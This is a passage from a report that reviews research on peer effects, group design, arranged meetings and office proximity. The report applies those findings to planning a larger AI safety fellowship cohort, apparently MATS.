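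College students also have years to drop one set of friends and find another. In a fellowship of ten or twelve weeks, anyone who takes a month to find friends has used at least a third of the program. Fellows who share housing and an office see each other so often that their friendships may settle early. Having many possible friends to choose from should therefore matter most in the first two weeks, when people are still deciding whom to sit with.

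Selection may weaken the effects on friendship too. Everyone in the cohort has applied to work on AI safety, so any two fellows share an interest that is rare elsewhere. That leaves fewer preferences for a larger cohort to satisfy. In Cheng and Xie's simulation, group size had less effect on sorting when people had fewer preferences. But once everyone cares about AI safety, fellows may pay more attention to the differences that remain, such as whether someone works on policy or runs experiments.

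Doctoral students who enter a department in the same year would make a closer comparison. They are selected adults who mostly work full time, and each has a supervisor but shares offices and seminars with the others. A department can't predict exactly how many people will accept its offers, so in some years it gets more students than it planned for, with the same supervisors and rooms. Comparing those years with ordinary ones would come close to a natural experiment in which only the number of students changes. MATS could try this with its own records, since it can't predict acceptances exactly either. But the surplus would usually be a handful of people, too few to show much about a planned doubling, and a program that planned to double would also hire staff and find more space.

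## Experiments with small groups inside large cohorts

The United States Air Force Academy and Harvard Business School each admit many more people a year than MATS does, and both divide them into standing groups mostly at random. Students have no say in who joins their group, whereas MATS fellows choose which streams to apply to. If one group later does better than another, that is therefore probably because of the people in it or something that happened to them together.

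### Squadrons of about thirty

At the Academy, the 30 or so freshmen in a squadron live in adjacent rooms and eat, study and play sports together. They have little chance to spend time with other freshmen. Classes mix students from all the squadrons, everyone takes the same required courses and exams, and nobody can pick an easier professor. Differences in grades between squadrons are therefore more likely to come from how the members live and study together than from who teaches them.

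*Does Your Cohort Matter?* (Carrell, Fullerton and West, 2009) found that freshmen earned higher grades when their squadron-mates had higher scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance test. The effect was much larger than in earlier studies of college students, and some of it lasted into later years.

Rearranging squadrons can raise a school's average grade only if some students gain more than others from a strong squadron-mate. If every student gained equally, moving a strong student to another squadron would help the new group exactly as much as it harmed the old one.

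Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, looked for such a difference in the records of six earlier classes. They predicted each student's grades from test scores, school record and background, and divided students into thirds by predicted grades. They estimated how each third's actual grades varied with the share of squadron-mates whose verbal scores were in the top quarter of their class. For the lowest third, three more high scorers in a squadron of 30 were associated with grades about 0.046 points higher, compared with an average grade of 2.8. They found no clear effect on the other two thirds. Moving high scorers into squadrons with the weakest students should therefore have helped those students and done little harm to the others.

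About 20 percent of the Academy's students were on academic probation, and its leaders wanted to reduce that share. They let the economists test the idea on the freshmen who arrived in 2007 and 2008, roughly 1,300 or 1,400 each year.

### An attempt to design better squadrons

Each year, the Academy randomly assigned half the freshmen to 20 ordinary squadrons, filled by its usual lottery, and the other half to 20 designed squadrons. For the designed squadrons, a computer program looked for the arrangement that gave the worst-placed weak student the largest possible share of high-scoring peers. The squadrons also had to be equal in size and balanced by sex, ethnicity and a few other characteristics.

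The program produced two kinds of squadron. One combined about 15 of the weakest students with about 15 of the strongest, and the other consisted mostly of students from the middle. The economists allowed this extreme sorting because a large change would be easier to detect. In the designed squadrons, high scorers made up 38 percent of the average weak student's peers, compared with 28 percent in earlier classes. Some earlier squadrons had reached 50 percent, so 38 percent was well within the range the Academy had already seen.

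The table compares the change in grades that the economists predicted with the difference they later observed between designed and ordinary squadrons.

| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weakest third of students saw their grades fall by about as much as the economists had expected them to rise. The middle third, for whom the economists had expected no real change, did better, and the average over all students barely changed. The loss to the weakest third was small, around a tenth of the usual spread in grades, and came mainly from the men. If the design had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eighteen.

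Chance is a much less plausible explanation for why the result differed from the prediction. Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming their original estimate was right. The weakest students gained in 961 simulations and had a statistically significant loss in only one.

The original estimate doesn't seem to have been a fluke either. It held in both halves of the historical records, and the pattern was similar in the ordinary squadrons during the experiment. There was also no warning in the records about squadrons with many weak and many strong students. The economists defined such squadrons in five ways, and by four of them the weakest students had done slightly better there than elsewhere, though the differences could have been due to chance. But few of the earlier students had lived in such a squadron, so the records were a weak check on a design that created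 them on purpose.

### How students sorted themselves inside the squadrons

According to the economists, the group that mattered was the few squadron-mates a freshman chose to study and spend free time with, not the whole squadron. A weak student in an ordinary squadron had a limited number of similar students to choose from, but a designed squadron had about 15, enough to form a separate circle.

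To test this, they asked second- and third-year students to name up to five people they had studied with as freshmen and up to five friends. Weak students in designed squadrons would have named more weak students even if they had chosen at random, because more were available. The economists therefore simulated random choices within each squadron and compared the results with the names students gave. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the choices of weak students in designed squadrons and those of weak students in ordinary ones.

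| Type of squadron-mate | Study partners, if chosen at random | Study partners, actual | Friends, if chosen at random | Friends, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +12.5 | +17.1 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Middle third | −10.5 | −21.4 | −11.4 | −10.5 |
| Top third | −2.0 | +4.2 | −2.2 | −9.5 |
| High verbal scorers | +10.3 | +6.4 | +11.2 | +0.4 |

The friendships fit the explanation well. Weak students had many more high scorers around them but hardly any more high-scoring friends, and they had even more weak students as friends than the number available would predict.

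The data on study partners fit the avoidance explanation less well than the data on friends. The share of weak students' study partners who were high scorers didn't fall and may have risen, though by less than it would have if students had chosen at random. Weak students also studied with the top third a little more than random choice would predict. The largest change was a drop in study partners from the middle third, about twice what availability alone would have caused. If grades depend more on study partners than on friends, this drop may have hurt weak students more than avoiding top students did.

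Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reject this possibility. They have no direct evidence of what students in the middle contribute, but these students may remember being confused by the same problem a week earlier, or have friends among both stronger and weaker students.

The survey also has weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, stronger students replied more often, and they were recalling friendships from a year or two before. But students from designed and ordinary squadrons replied at similar rates, and the effects on grades among those who replied resembled the effects in the full experiment. The Academy's records also give the survey some support. Freshmen could choose their roommates in the second semester, and weak students in designed squadrons chose a roommate from the top third 9.5 percentage points less often than those in ordinary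 squadrons. The availability of such roommates explained only 4.7 points of the difference.

A fellowship could make the same mistake with fields of research. Suppose a program wants governance and interpretability fellows to learn from each other, and puts 15 of each into a group of 30. Each fellow would still have 14 others from the same field, and could choose all five of their close friends from among them. The few fellows who had worked in both policy and machine learning might do more to get the two fields to mix than another five specialists in either field.

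In a smaller group, members have less opportunity to split into subgroups of similar people. In a group of six with three fellows from each of two fields, each fellow has only two groupmates from the same field, so working with the whole group means working with the other field too. But fellows can still have lunch with people outside the group, which freshmen at the Academy mostly could not do, so a small mixed group would need some shared work to keep its members together.

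The result also suggests that improving on random groups, such as the discussion groups MATS once ran, is harder than it looks. The economists had a large set of records, a clear goal and unusual control over where people lived, which is much more than a director has when arranging groups by intuition. Even so, the weakest students would have done better in ordinary squadrons.

### Former founders at Harvard Business School

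Harvard's groups, called sections, are much larger than squadrons. Each has 80 to 95 students, who take the same first-year courses together in the same classroom. Students can't switch sections. The ties they form are strong enough that the school organizes much of each 25th reunion by section.

Lerner and Malmendier (2013), in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, studied how students who had already started a company affected their classmates' decisions to start one. The school first placed about 200 students in sections at random. It then assigned the rest one at a time, in random order, to the section where each would best balance characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, home region and previous industry. The school didn't balance the number of former founders, because its software usually filed them under "general management" with many other people. A section of 80 had about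 four former founders on average, but some sections had none and one had 12.

The economists used records of 5,897 students who graduated between 1997 and 2004, and based their main results on the 60 sections with the fullest records. They counted students who said at graduation that they had started a company or were about to. They left out the former founders, who may be more likely to start another company regardless of who their classmates are.

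Earlier studies, mostly of workplaces and regions, had found that people with entrepreneurial colleagues or neighbors were more likely to become entrepreneurs. At Harvard, having more former founders in a section made the other students less likely to start companies. An increase of 2.9 percentage points in the share of former founders, or two or three people in a section, cut the share of other students starting companies from 3.9 to 2.9 percent, which is slightly less than one founder in a section of 80.

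Lerner and Malmendier then searched for companies that had succeeded by July 2011, which meant going public, selling for more than $5 million, or reaching 50 employees or $5 million in annual revenue. Only 26 founders met this standard. The presence of former founders had no clear effect on the number of successful founders, and the decline was entirely among founders who did not meet this standard.

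The economists therefore think that former founders helped classmates recognize weak ideas before acting on them. Students and alumni told them in interviews that aspiring founders took their plans to these classmates, who had more credibility than others with equal analytical skills. A student planning a delivery service for college dormitories, for example, might learn from someone who had run one that it makes money for only a few months of the year.

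If fellows do the same for research ideas, a cohort with excellent informal feedback could end up with fewer projects than one with none. A program that judged peer learning by the number of papers or new organizations would mistake this benefit for a harm. To avoid this, it would need to know which projects fellows had dropped and why.

### Did former founders really screen out weak ideas?

It is hard to tell whether former founders also discouraged some good ideas, because successful founders made up only 0.4 percent of the students without previous experience, or about one for every three sections. Losing a few of them would matter a great deal, but it would be hard to detect in data from 60 sections.

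Failures also far outnumber successes, so if both fell by the same percentage, the raw counts would seem to show a fall in failures alone. Lerner and Malmendier checked this by studying failed companies as a share of all new ones. In every version of the test, the share was lower where there were more former founders, and in most versions the result was unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence for screening than the raw counts.

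However, "failed" covers everyone who planned to start a company and did not meet the threshold for success. A profitable firm with 20 employees and $3 million in revenue would count as a failure, as would a plan abandoned the month after graduation. The economists got similar results with higher thresholds of $25 million and $100 million, but those count even more decent businesses as failures. So former founders may have talked classmates out of modest companies as well as bad ones.

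The economists considered two other explanations for this effect. Former founders might have made their classmates more interested in entrepreneurship courses, where students learned to judge ideas for themselves, but students with more former founders in their section took no more of these courses. Former founders' stories about how hard it is to run a company might also have discouraged all but the most promising candidates, without anyone discussing a particular plan. Such stories might have led students to avoid the courses as well, but students did not avoid them.

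General discouragement should also be stronger where the former founders had failed. The economists found no clear difference between the influence of successful and unsuccessful former founders, but the test was weak. They classified 42 percent as successful and 19 percent as unsuccessful, and could not find out about the rest. They counted the rest as failures in the test, so about two thirds of the "failed" group had unknown outcomes.

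Another piece of evidence is that the share of students starting companies varied 44 percent less among sections with many former founders than among sections with few. The economists reason that if a section has several former founders, at least one will probably have the experience to see what is wrong with a plan, whereas with only one or two, it depends on who they are. The same reasoning applies to a mistake in a talk that only a specialist would notice. But the share has less room to vary in sections where few people start companies, and most of the differences became unclear when the economists allowed for this in their sections with the fullest records.

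Former founders could also have reduced the number of new companies by hiring classmates who would otherwise have become founders. Between 23 and 30 percent of former founders started another company after graduating, so two or three extra former founders would start about half a company to one company. If each of those companies hired one such classmate, that could account for most of the decline without any advice from former founders. This probably didn't happen every time, but it could be part of the explanation, and it isn't among the three explanations that Lerner and Malmendier discuss.

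Sections with many former founders also differed clearly from those with few on six of 68 other characteristics, when chance alone would produce three or four. For example, they had fewer graduates of elite colleges. The economists adjusted for several characteristics, but 60 sections are too few to adjust for all of them. The assignment makes it fairly convincing that former founders changed what their classmates did. How they did so is much less clear, because nobody recorded who talked to whom.

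If experienced peers improve other people's decisions, a program has to decide how to distribute them. Suppose a cohort of 120 includes six fellows who have already led a research project, and the program randomly divides the cohort into six groups of 20. Each group has a 33 percent chance of getting none of the six, so on average about two groups will have none. The program could avoid this by assigning one to each group.

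Spreading experienced people across groups helps overall only if the first one in a group adds more than the second. If each adds the same amount, it helps some groups exactly as much as it hurts others, as with strong students in squadrons. Lerner and Malmendier's idea that one good critic may be enough is a reason to spread them out, and so is fairness. Doing so is also a much milder change than the Academy's, since a random draw would often produce a similar spread.

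### Ties between sections

Standing groups could make people less likely to work with anyone outside them. Harvard's business plan contest gives a rare measure of this, because students entered in their second year, when they could choose partners from any section. Lerner and Malmendier report that 33 percent of the pairs of teammates between 1998 and 2004 came from the same section. If students had ignored sections, the figure would have been about 9 percent.

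Students were therefore about five times as likely to team up with a given section-mate as with a given student from another section. A similar figure for streams at MATS could mean that fellows in the same stream already had similar interests. Harvard had spread backgrounds across the sections, so most of the difference probably comes from the year students spent together. The sections score about 0.26 on Currarini and colleagues' index of homophily, where 1 would mean complete separation.

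Two thirds of the pairs still crossed sections, so the groups were far from closed. We also can't tell how many of the students who paired within their section would otherwise have found a partner elsewhere, and how many would not have entered the contest.

For a fellowship, it matters a great deal whether partnerships within groups replace partnerships between groups or add to them. Suppose a cohort of 120 is divided into groups of ten, and fellows are five times as likely to start a project with a given groupmate as with a given outsider. Groupmates would make up 8 percent of a fellow's peers but 29 percent of their project partners. If each fellow has time for only a fixed number of projects, partnerships between groups would fall by nearly a quarter. If the partnerships within groups are additional, those between groups would not fall. The multiple may be lower than five in a fellowship,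 since ten or twelve weeks together should create less loyalty than an academic year.

### Group size, and having a group at all

Every freshman at the Academy had a squadron, and every first-year student at Harvard had a section. Researchers could therefore learn how a group's membership affected students, but not what students would have missed without a group. Neither study included anyone like a fellow with no streammates, who may be the person a director most wants to help.

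Neither study shows how large a group should be. The Academy's squadrons all had about 30 freshmen. Harvard's sections shrank to about 80 students with the class of 1998, but the school added an accelerated program at the same time. Comparing squadrons with sections wouldn't help, because the Academy study measured grades and the Harvard study measured new companies.

To learn whether standing groups help, a program could randomly assign half its fellows to groups and let the other half choose whom to spend time with. But the two halves would affect each other. If the groups eat lunch together every day, the remaining fellows have fewer people to join, and the groups would look better partly because they had made things worse for everyone else. The program could reduce this problem by giving all the fellows in one office groups and none in another, but then it would be comparing offices too.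 Testing group size is easier, since everybody can have a group. For example, a program could split a cohort of 120 into twelve groups of five and six groups of ten.

Either trial would take a long time. Members of a group influence one another, so the number of groups limits what a program can learn more than the number of fellows does. Lerner and Malmendier's main analysis covered nearly 5,000 students but had only 60 sections to compare. The Academy's experiment used 80 squadrons over two years and had only about a 60 percent chance of clearly detecting the improvement the economists expected. A fellowship that ran three cohorts a year with twelve groups in each would need more than two years to reach 80 groups and would have to keep the rest of the program much the same throughout.

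## Experiments that arrange meetings between peers

Standing groups determine whom a fellow sees for weeks. Organizers can also arrange single meetings between people who might never talk otherwise, which costs less and doesn't change the rest of the program. If each of 120 fellows gets to know only ten others, more than nine in ten pairs remain strangers. To test whether arranged meetings achieve anything, researchers have chosen at random who meets whom, first among medical scientists and then among startup founders.

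### Ninety minutes in the same room

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, studied how much search costs, the time and effort of finding a suitable partner, limit collaboration between scientists. Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. The researchers worked with its administrators to require applicants to attend an evening event, and 402 people attended over three nights.

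Each night, the researchers randomly divided participants among four rooms, with 28 to 43 people in each. Every participant had a poster stating a research question, why it mattered and what the project needed. Half the room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all participants, including those in other rooms. Applications were due about five weeks later and had to name at least two people.

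Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28 percent of those in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 percent of those in different rooms, a 75 percent increase from a very low base. Of about 6,700 same-room pairs, 19 applied together, compared with the 11 expected at the different-room rate. The three evenings therefore produced about eight extra pairs of co-applicants, or one for every 50 participants.

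Even those eight are uncertain. The simplest estimate is a rise of 0.12 percentage points with a standard error of 0.07, so the true effect could plausibly range from a slight fall to an increase of about 160 percent. Boudreau and colleagues report a narrower range of 4 to 112 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that standard error.

It is also unclear whether the eight pairs increased total collaboration. Someone who found a partner in the room might otherwise have applied with a colleague who wasn't at the event. Most applications (148 of 224) included only one participant from the event. Participants could join several applications, so a new partnership didn't have to replace an old one, but their time was limited. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room pairs and from other pairs, so there is no sign that the meetings led to better or worse projects.

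At Harvard, everyone had a booklet of participants' interests, so if the effect is real, meeting in person added something the booklet did not. That makes the result more interesting for a fellowship, where a directory of interests is the obvious cheap way to help 120 people find each other.

Sharing a room didn't guarantee a conversation. In a follow-up to the same experiment, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, used electronic badges that recorded when two participants faced each other at close range, and got usable data for 306 people. Their figures imply that about 17 percent of same-room pairs talked for at least a minute, compared with about 5 percent of pairs from different rooms, who could meet during the break. If the room mattered only because it led people to talk, each extra conversation raised the chance of a joint application by about one percentage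 point. This very rough estimate suggests that guaranteeing two people a conversation would raise that chance several times as much as putting them in the same room.

### Partners from the same field and from neighboring ones

The extra grant applications came from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The published counts imply that about 1.3 percent of these pairs applied together if they had shared a room, and 0.4 percent if they had not. (The paper's text gives 0.94 percent for the first figure, which seems to be the increase.) For pairs from different areas, the rate was 0.14 percent either way. Only 20 same-area pairs applied together, so their rates are imprecise.

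Introductions can help show whether people fail to collaborate because they can't find each other or because they lack common ground. At Harvard, scientists in the same area apparently had trouble finding each other, even with an online database of everyone's publications. A meeting was not enough for those in different areas. The grants were meant to combine expertise in imaging with knowledge of disease, but pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician showed no sign of gaining more than others from sharing a room.

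Lane and colleagues then followed participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. Here, however, sharing a room made no clear difference on average to how many papers a pair wrote together, how often they cited each other or how much they took up each other's topics. They therefore looked separately at pairs with more and less in common.

Their best-known result concerns pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, such as one person working on neurology and the other on both neurology and hormones. For these pairs, talking at the event led to an estimated 1.2 more joint papers. But only about 300 pairs, 1.9 percent of the sample, overlapped in this way, and roughly 80 of them had shared a room. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more, so there may be no gain.

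The evidence on topics is somewhat better. Librarians and computer programs tag medical papers with standard keywords, and Lane and colleagues counted a keyword as passing between two scientists if one had used it before the event and the other took it up only afterwards. Pairs who already shared 3 to 11 keywords exchanged more if they had shared a room, while pairs with fewer or more in common showed no clear gain. For pairs in the 3 to 11 range, keywords passed between partners made up an estimated 7.7 percent of their later keywords if they had talked, and 4.1 percent if they had not. The difference is about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper carries.

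Pairs in the same clinical area had gained most in grant applications, but those who had shared a room cited each other less over the next six years, by about 0.4 citations per pair. They may also have written fewer papers together. Lane and colleagues suspect rivalry, since a scientist who sees a competitor's plans may avoid the topic or be reluctant to draw attention to the competitor's work. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The researchers' model of the effect of talking, rather than sharing a room, predicted that same-area pairs who talked would cite each other minus 2.2 times, which is impossible.

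Lane and colleagues suggest that the short-term and long-term results differ because people with a deadline turn to partners whose work they already understand, while people with several years can work with someone less similar. A fellowship of ten or twelve weeks is much closer to the grant deadline than to several years. Introducing fellows from the same field should therefore start the most projects during the program, but introducing those from neighboring fields may do more for their later research. Two fellows working on the same question could become rivals, so an organizer who introduces them might encourage them to divide the question early.

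### Two days of advice between founders

A fellow can benefit from a meeting without starting a joint project, for instance by learning a better way of working. Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) tested this in *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* At a retreat in January 2016, they randomly paired 100 founders of young Indian technology companies. Each pair spent about two days discussing how to manage employees, grow their companies and stay ahead of competitors, and each founder left with a checklist of goals.

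Before the retreat, the founders reported how often they set shared goals, measured employees' performance, gave direct feedback and clarified what a project should achieve. The researchers called those who did these things often "active" managers and the others "passive". They compared founders whose partners differed by one standard deviation on this scale, roughly the difference between doing these things weekly and monthly. Two years later, founders with the more active partner had companies that were 28 percent larger, and their chance of still being in business was 85 percent rather than 75. The journal version, *When does advice impact startup performance?*, gives the same differences but calls the two styles formal and informal.

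Everyone in the experiment had a partner, so we can't tell whether advice helped on average. Companies whose founders met a clearly active manager had about 11 employees after the retreat, while those whose founders met a clearly passive one shrank to about four within two years, counting closed companies as zero. The passive managers may have given harmful advice, or their partners' companies may have shrunk anyway. If the advice was harmful, a program that pairs people at random will spread bad habits along with good ones.

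Active managers also tended to run larger companies and to have attended better business schools, so their partners might have gained from something other than management advice. Chatterji and colleagues still found the result after adjusting for factors including the partner's business training, funding, company size and age. When they interviewed founders later that year, those with more active partners used more management-related words to describe the changes they had made. Both checks support the researchers' explanation, but neither shows what the partners told each other.

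Founders with business degrees hardly responded to their partner's style. There were only 23 of them, but if the difference is real, pairing active managers with untrained founders should help more than pairing them with business graduates. However, the Air Force Academy designed its squadrons on similar reasoning, and its weakest students did worse. Pairs remove one cause of that failure, since a founder with a single partner can't leave for a more familiar group. In a fellowship, the equivalent would be to pair newcomers with fellows who already have good research habits, such as showing rough results early.

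### Talkative partners and people who know nobody

The success of a short conversation also depends on how much the other person says. *Conversations and idea generation* (Hasan and Koning, 2019) describes an experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned people at a startup bootcamp to talk to each other. According to Roberto's *Creating Great Ideas* (2017), the experiment took place in the first week of an entrepreneurship academy in India in the summer of 2014. Participants who were open to new experiences produced better product ideas after talking with extroverts, whom the researchers took to be more willing to share information. Koning told Myers, who wrote about the study for Harvard Business School's alumni, that open people can even produce worse ideas if their partner is particularly introverted.

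Organizers can choose a format that depends less on how outgoing fellows are. On the Harvard posters, every participant answered three questions in writing, so anyone walking past could see what even a shy scientist needed. A fellowship could ask both partners to send each other half a page before they meet, including one problem they are stuck on.

People's existing friendships also matter. *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance* (Hasan and Koning, 2019) describes an experiment on how teams at a bootcamp affected those working near them. If a team's members had no earlier ties to others at the bootcamp, its prototype was better when nearby teams did well. An improvement of one standard deviation in the neighbors' performance went with an improvement of two thirds of a standard deviation in the team's own. Teams with many earlier ties talked less to their neighbors.

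Arranged meetings are therefore likely to help most when fellows know few people in the cohort, as in the first week or two of the program. They are also likely to help newcomers more than fellows who arrive with several former classmates. The quick one-to-one introductions that fellows once organized at MATS would fit well in the first week or two.

### How many meetings one extra collaboration takes

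Suppose any two fellows have a 1 percent chance of starting a project together, and a meeting arranged at random raises that chance by half, to 1.5 percent. These numbers are illustrative and neither comes from a fellowship. Each meeting adds half a percentage point, so it takes 200 meetings, on average, to produce one extra collaboration. Pairing off all 120 fellows once makes 60 meetings, so a program would need between three and four rounds.

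If each meeting between two fellows lasts half an hour, 200 meetings use 200 hours of fellows' time, or five weeks of one fellow's work. That is worthwhile if the collaboration leads to an important paper or a new organization, but not if it ends with an abandoned draft. Fellows would presumably also get some advice and make a few friends in the other 199 meetings.

The answer depends heavily on how likely two fellows are to work together without a meeting. In the table, the increase stays at one half and only this starting chance varies.

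| Chance without a meeting | Chance with a meeting | Meetings per extra collaboration | Rounds of pairing 120 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 0.3 percent | 1,000 | 17 |
| 1 percent | 1.5 percent | 200 | 3.3 |
| 5 percent | 7.5 percent | 40 | 0.7 |

In every row, two of every three collaborations that follow the meetings would have happened anyway. With a starting chance of 1 percent, for example, 200 pairs would form two projects without the meetings and three with them. An organizer who credits the meetings with all three projects will overestimate their effect threefold.

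A poster session may use fellows' time better than one-to-one meetings. Four rooms of 30 fellows contain 1,740 pairs. If sharing a room raises each pair's chance of collaborating by 0.12 percentage points, as it did at Harvard, a 90-minute session produces about two extra collaborations for 180 hours of fellows' time. The same 180 hours would allow 180 half-hour meetings, which would produce 0.9 collaborations on the illustrative numbers. Fellows at a poster session can skip unpromising posters and spend longer at good ones, but fellows in an assigned pair can't choose whom they talk to. However, everyone at Harvard had come for a grant that required a partner, whereas most fellows already have a project, so they might read the posters with interest but not start a collaboration.

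### Matching at random or by interest

The last row of the table shows why a program might match fellows by interest. If it can identify pairs with a 5 percent chance of working together, it needs a fifth as many meetings as it would with random pairs, whose chance is 1 percent. At Harvard, the relative increase from meeting was larger for scientists in the same clinical area than for the rest, although fellows with obvious shared interests might be expected to find each other without help, in which case a meeting would raise their chance by less than half.

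A program that matched only by field would fail to introduce fellows whose shared interests don't appear on an application form, and fellows would group by field even more than they already do. Lane and colleagues' results on keywords suggest aiming for partial overlap. For example, an organizer could introduce two fellows who use the same method on different questions, or introduce a governance fellow who needs to understand a safety test to an empirical fellow who has run it.

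Organizers could also choose pairs for their position in the network. Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018) describe such a trial at the University of Florida in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*. They mapped who had published or held grants together, identified communities of researchers, and randomly chose which communities would receive the treatment. In each chosen community, they offered money to two people who had not recently worked together and whose collaboration would most shorten the paths between its members. Granovetter's argument about weak ties supports creating the same kind of link. Randomizing whole communities also lets researchers see whether a new partnership adds to the total or just replaces another, which the Harvard comparison of pairs could not show.

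Random matching needs no map or questionnaire, and fellows can't resent the organizer's choice of partner. It also lets the program fairly compare pairs who met with pairs who did not. A reasonable compromise is to match at random in the first week, when organizers know little about what fellows will work on, and by interest once fellows have chosen their projects.

### Meeting once or several times

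None of these experiments varied how often the same people met. The Harvard scientists spent 90 minutes in a crowded room, while the Indian founders spent two days with one partner. Their results can't be compared directly because the first study counted joint applications and the second counted employees.

The partner's management style had roughly twice as much effect on growth for the ten pairs of founders who lived in the same metropolitan area. Chatterji and colleagues think these founders may have kept advising each other after the two-day retreat, but the researchers can't separate the effect of later advice from that of what partners said during the retreat. A local partner might also give advice that suits the city's job market, and ten pairs is a very small sample.

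Advice probably improves when the same partners meet repeatedly. A partner who already knows the project doesn't need another 20 minutes of background, and can ask whether last week's suggestion worked. Partners who know they will meet again also have more reason to be helpful. But each repeat meeting takes time that a fellow could have spent meeting somebody new.

If each of the 120 fellows has ten half-hour slots over the program, they could meet ten people once (600 pairs) or two people five times each (120 pairs). If a first meeting raises a pair's chance of collaborating by half a percentage point, the 600 pairs produce three extra collaborations. To match that, five meetings would have to raise a pair's chance from 1 percent to 3.5 percent. That might happen for a well-chosen pair, but it seems optimistic for two people with nothing in common. If the aim is honest comments on drafts,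 two regular partners could easily be more useful than ten strangers.

Fellows can also make this choice themselves. A program could arrange several first meetings at random, then reserve a weekly half hour for those who want to keep meeting someone they liked. This would reduce some of the mixing between fields, since people would probably choose others from their own, but it would avoid making an ill-matched pair meet five times.

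A program that tested its meetings by counting joint projects would need about 4,900 meetings, or ten rounds in each of slightly more than eight cohorts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent of pairs to 1.5 percent. More common outcomes require far fewer meetings. If 10 percent of pairs who never had an arranged meeting exchanged comments on their research, compared with 20 percent of pairs who did have one, about 130 meetings would usually be enough to show the difference. A single cohort could hold that many in three rounds.

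## Shared offices, distance and remote participation

Most conversations between fellows are unplanned. They start in the coffee queue, or when someone complains aloud about something on their screen, and who takes part depends largely on who is nearby. The layout of an office therefore affects which fellows get to know each other, even if whoever assigned the desks didn't consider this.

### How contact falls with distance

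In the 1970s, Thomas Allen studied how often engineers discussed technical matters with colleagues who worked at different distances from them. Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, describe the result as an inverse square law. If two engineers' desks are twice as far apart, the chance that they communicate regularly is a quarter as high. Under this law, two people 20 meters apart are 75 percent less likely to communicate regularly than two people 10 meters apart, and two people 50 meters apart are 96 percent less likely. Most of the decline therefore occurs well before 50 meters, with no sudden drop at that distance, although people often summarize Allen's work as a 50-meter limit beyond which weekly technical communication is rare.

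This gives a rough way to estimate how growth affects a cohort that shares one large room. Suppose the room is round, each fellow takes up about ten square meters, and two fellows whose desks are 5 meters apart have a 40 percent chance of talking about research in a given week. An inverse square law would give chances above 100 percent at very short distances, so suppose the chance is also 40 percent for anyone closer than 5 meters. The table shows how many regular contacts a fellow in the middle of the room would have.

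| Distance from the fellow's desk | Other fellows at that distance | Average chance of weekly contact | Regular contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 meters | 6.5 | 40 percent | 2.6 |
| 5 to 10 meters | 22.5 | 18 percent | 4.2 |
| 10 to 20 meters | 90 | 5 percent | 4.2 |

A cohort of 30 fits within 10 meters, so the fellow has about seven regular contacts. A cohort of 120 also fills the outer ring, which raises the number to about eleven. The outer ring has four times as many people as the one inside it, but each is a quarter as likely to talk to the fellow, so both rings add the same number of contacts. Theories of group size disagree about whether people in larger groups know more people or the same number. On these assumptions they know somewhat more, but the number of contacts grows much more slowly than the cohort, so network density falls from 23 percent to 9 percent.

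The 40 percent figure is invented, and fellows with laptops move around more than engineers did in the 1970s. Allen and colleagues warn that even people who sit very close together may not communicate, and that the probability stays low unless they have some other relationship. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare plot communication against distance separately for engineers in the same department and in different ones. The equivalent of a department at MATS is a stream. Two fellows from different streams could sit next to each other for ten weeks and never discuss research because neither knows what to ask.

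Allen's curve also doesn't show how much nearness itself increases communication. Managers usually seat people together because they already work together, so some of the extra talk between neighbors would have happened wherever they sat. To isolate the effect of nearness, researchers need people to move for reasons unrelated to whom they want to work with.

### Laboratories that had to move

When a university in Paris removed asbestos from its Jussieu campus, laboratories had to relocate as their turn for renovation came. The work took 17 years, according to Clancy, who writes about research on innovation. Space was limited, so scientists couldn't freely choose their new neighbors. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2017) used these constraints to study what happened when laboratories ended up in the same place.

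Being in the same place made the scientists in Paris more likely to collaborate. Catalini attributes this to search costs, which the poster sessions at Harvard Medical School were also meant to reduce. The Paris evidence is stronger in one respect, because the scientists were going to work as usual rather than attending an event where they were supposed to find partners.

The laboratories were on one campus both before and after they moved, so most of these scientists could presumably have walked to each other's buildings at any time. If a short walk is enough to keep scientists from finding each other, a flight of stairs may do the same to fellows in a program that rents several floors or neighboring buildings and regards them as being in one place.

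Clancy also concludes from this and other evidence that people need to be near each other to start and consolidate a relationship, but much less so to keep it productive. If so, fellows who began a project in the same office could finish it after dispersing to different countries, though fellows who had never met would probably not begin one.

If Clancy is right, a program that can bring people together for only part of its length should do so early. MATS did the opposite in 2022, when its first full-scale cohort spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. This order let fellows study the basics at home before coming to do research, but it left them without the chance to bump into each other for more than a third of the program. MATS has since dropped the online weeks.

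Fellows in the extension phase of early 2024 had already spent ten weeks together, and some still felt isolated once they separated. This doesn't contradict Clancy's claim, which is about innovation. Two people can keep writing a paper over video calls while both miss having company at lunch, so a program can't judge cohesion by whether joint projects continue.

We also don't know how quickly working near each other affects people. People in neighboring laboratories may have years to get to know each other, while fellows have ten or twelve weeks. But fellows often arrive knowing hardly anyone, so they have more reason than members of an established laboratory to talk to whoever sits beside them.

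### Living and working at Lighthaven

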